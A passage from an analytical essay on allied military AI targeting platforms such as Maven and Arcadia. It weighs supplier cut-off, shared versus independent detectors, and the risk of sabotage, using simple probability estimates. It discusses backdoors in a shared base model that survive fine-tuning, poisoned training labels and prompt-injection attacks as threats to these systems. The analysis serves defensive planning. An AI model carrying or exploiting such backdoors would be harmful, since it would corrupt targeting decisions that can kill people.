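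Even if Mosley is right, a customer can lose a system in slower ways. The table covers a platform that runs on the customer's own servers. The speeds are rough estimates.

| What the customer loses | What happens | How soon it would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Access, through a remote switch | The whole platform stops | Within minutes |
| Outside cloud services | Any model or application that runs there stops | Within minutes |
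| Support staff | Faults take longer to repair | Days or weeks |
| Updates | Known weaknesses stay open, and new sensors may not connect | Weeks or months |
| Export licences, a government's permission to supply technology abroad | The firm may have to stop updates and support even if it wants to continue | Weeks or months, depending on the order |

A customer that loses a system gradually has time to react. But if Washington withdrew the export licences, NATO might have only months to replace a platform that took more than a year to become fully operational.

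### What do separate systems buy?

Suppose saboteurs have a 5% chance of compromising each of three national detectors in a given year, and these chances are independent. The chance that they compromise at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.05)³ ≈ 14%

and the chance that they compromise all three is 0.05³, or about 0.01%. If the partners instead share one detector with the same 5% risk, it fails for all of them or for none.

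| | Three independent systems | One common system |
|---|---|---|
| At least one partner affected | 14% | 5% |
| At least two partners affected | 0.7% | 5% |
| All three affected | 0.01% | 5% |
| Average number of partners affected | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Separate systems make it more likely that at least one partner is affected and much less likely that all are affected at once, but they do not reduce the average number affected. They are the better choice if two working detectors are enough to continue the mission, but not if a single false report can do irreparable harm, for instance by leading one partner to attack another state's ship.

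The partners' risks are unlikely to be equal. Suppose three partners with separate systems face risks of 2%, 5% and 15%. A common detector guarded as well as the best national one would reduce the weakest partner's risk from 15% to 2%, while the strongest would gain nothing. However, if a saboteur could corrupt the common detector through the weakest partner, every partner might face a risk of 15% or more. This may help to explain why the states building alternatives are large ones with their own software firms.

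### When separate systems share a part

The figure of 0.01% depends on the systems being truly independent. Suppose all three national detectors start from the same base model, which has a 3% chance of containing a backdoor that survives fine-tuning. Each detector also has a separate 2% chance of compromise from its own labels, engineers or servers. Each partner's total risk is still about 5%. But if s is the risk from the shared part and r the risk from each partner's own part, the chance that all three fail is

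s + (1 − s)·r³ = 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.02³ ≈ 3%

or about 240 times the figure for independent systems. The partners would have paid for three detectors and still have most of the common risk.

A shared cloud or data source has the same effect. Three well-built systems that all use images from one satellite company will miss a launcher that somebody has erased from those images. Services that seem separate can also overlap. Starshield has its own terminals and stronger encryption, but it relies on Starlink's satellites. ČT24's *Omezení „Hvězdného štítu” Ukrajině odhalilo zranitelnost moderních armád* puts the government's own satellites in the hundreds and Starlink's at about eleven thousand, and explains that the two groups pass data to each other by laser. An army that kept Starlink as a reserve for Starshield might therefore lose both.

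Maven and Arcadia may also overlap. Mistral is one of Maven's model suppliers and is also helping to build Arcadia. If both platforms used the same Mistral model, a backdoor in it could affect both. There seems to be no public information on whether they do.

Even systems with no common parts may face the same attacker. An intelligence service that learns how to recruit labellers in one country can try the same method in the next. Some attacks also work on models from different firms, as the prompt injection competition showed. Real figures for separate systems will therefore probably lie between 0.01% and 5%, but nobody has the data to narrow that range.

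### Designs in between

With national copies of common software, each partner runs the same platform on its own servers. A dishonest administrator in one country cannot reach the other copies, and a partner can disconnect from the supplier without disconnecting anyone else. But a sabotaged update can still reach everyone. The partners could let one of them install each update two weeks before the rest, which would expose crude faults but probably not a backdoor. The delay would also leave the others without the latest security fixes.

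In source code escrow, a neutral third party keeps a copy of the code and releases it under agreed conditions, for example if the supplier stops providing updates. This protects the partners against abandonment only if someone can use the code. The code for a platform with dozens of applications and connections to military systems may be useless to engineers who have never built it, so the partners should have an outside team build a working copy from the escrow files once a year. They should also obtain any export permission in advance, because a government that blocks updates might also block the release of the code.

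Replaceable models make the partners less dependent on any one model supplier. NATO says Maven accepts models from several suppliers, and Palantir says it would welcome integration with Arcadia. If the partners discovered that a base model had a backdoor, they could switch to another model without rebuilding the platform. They would have to test the replacement first, and they would still depend on Palantir for the platform.

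A second independent system costs the most, so it makes sense only for the gravest decisions. As with two sensors, requiring two detectors to agree before anyone may fire makes it harder for saboteurs to fake a target but easier for them to hide a real launcher. If the detectors are independent and each has a 5% risk of compromise, there is a 0.25% chance that saboteurs control both, which they need to fake a target, and an almost 10% chance that they control at least one, which is enough to hide a launcher. The second detector needs a different base model, different training images and, if possible, different labellers, because otherwise it mostly adds cost.

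For most coalitions, the best compromise is probably a common platform with national copies and replaceable models, plus a second system for selecting targets. The common platform gives small partners protection they could not afford alone, and the second system limits the damage where a mistake could kill people. Maven and Arcadia might one day serve as each other's second system, but not until Arcadia can handle targeting.

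### Where the three positions really disagree

The dispute is partly about priorities and partly about factual assumptions. A government that expects a war next year may accept dependence on Palantir to get a working system now, while one that expects to use its system for twenty years may prefer to wait. More evidence would not necessarily resolve their disagreement about priorities.

Supporters of a common platform assume that sharing a system raises every partner's security to the level of the best, while critics fear that one weak partner will endanger all the others. Who is right depends largely on what each partner can change. Sharing adds little risk of sabotage if the weakest partner can only view the common map, but the critics have a stronger case if that partner can also label training images or install applications.

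The case for national systems assumes they would be more independent than the shared system they replace. A German platform with French software, American chips and the same base model as Maven might give Germany more control over its data but little extra protection against a poisoned model. Lists of each system's components could reveal such overlaps.

A federation of national systems depends on common standards that work under pressure. Justel and Palantir disagree about whether Maven complies with one set of these standards. Certification should settle that, but it would not show whether 32 national systems could exchange a warning within minutes when half of them had installed different updates.

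The hardest disagreement to settle is over whether the United States would cut off an ally. A supplier's government may be able to cut off an ally but never want to, and its intentions can change with an election. Europeans who trust the United States can reasonably say that it has strong reasons to keep NATO's command system running. The Starshield restrictions are evidence against this view, whoever ordered them, because the American government either imposed them or failed to stop them for eleven days.
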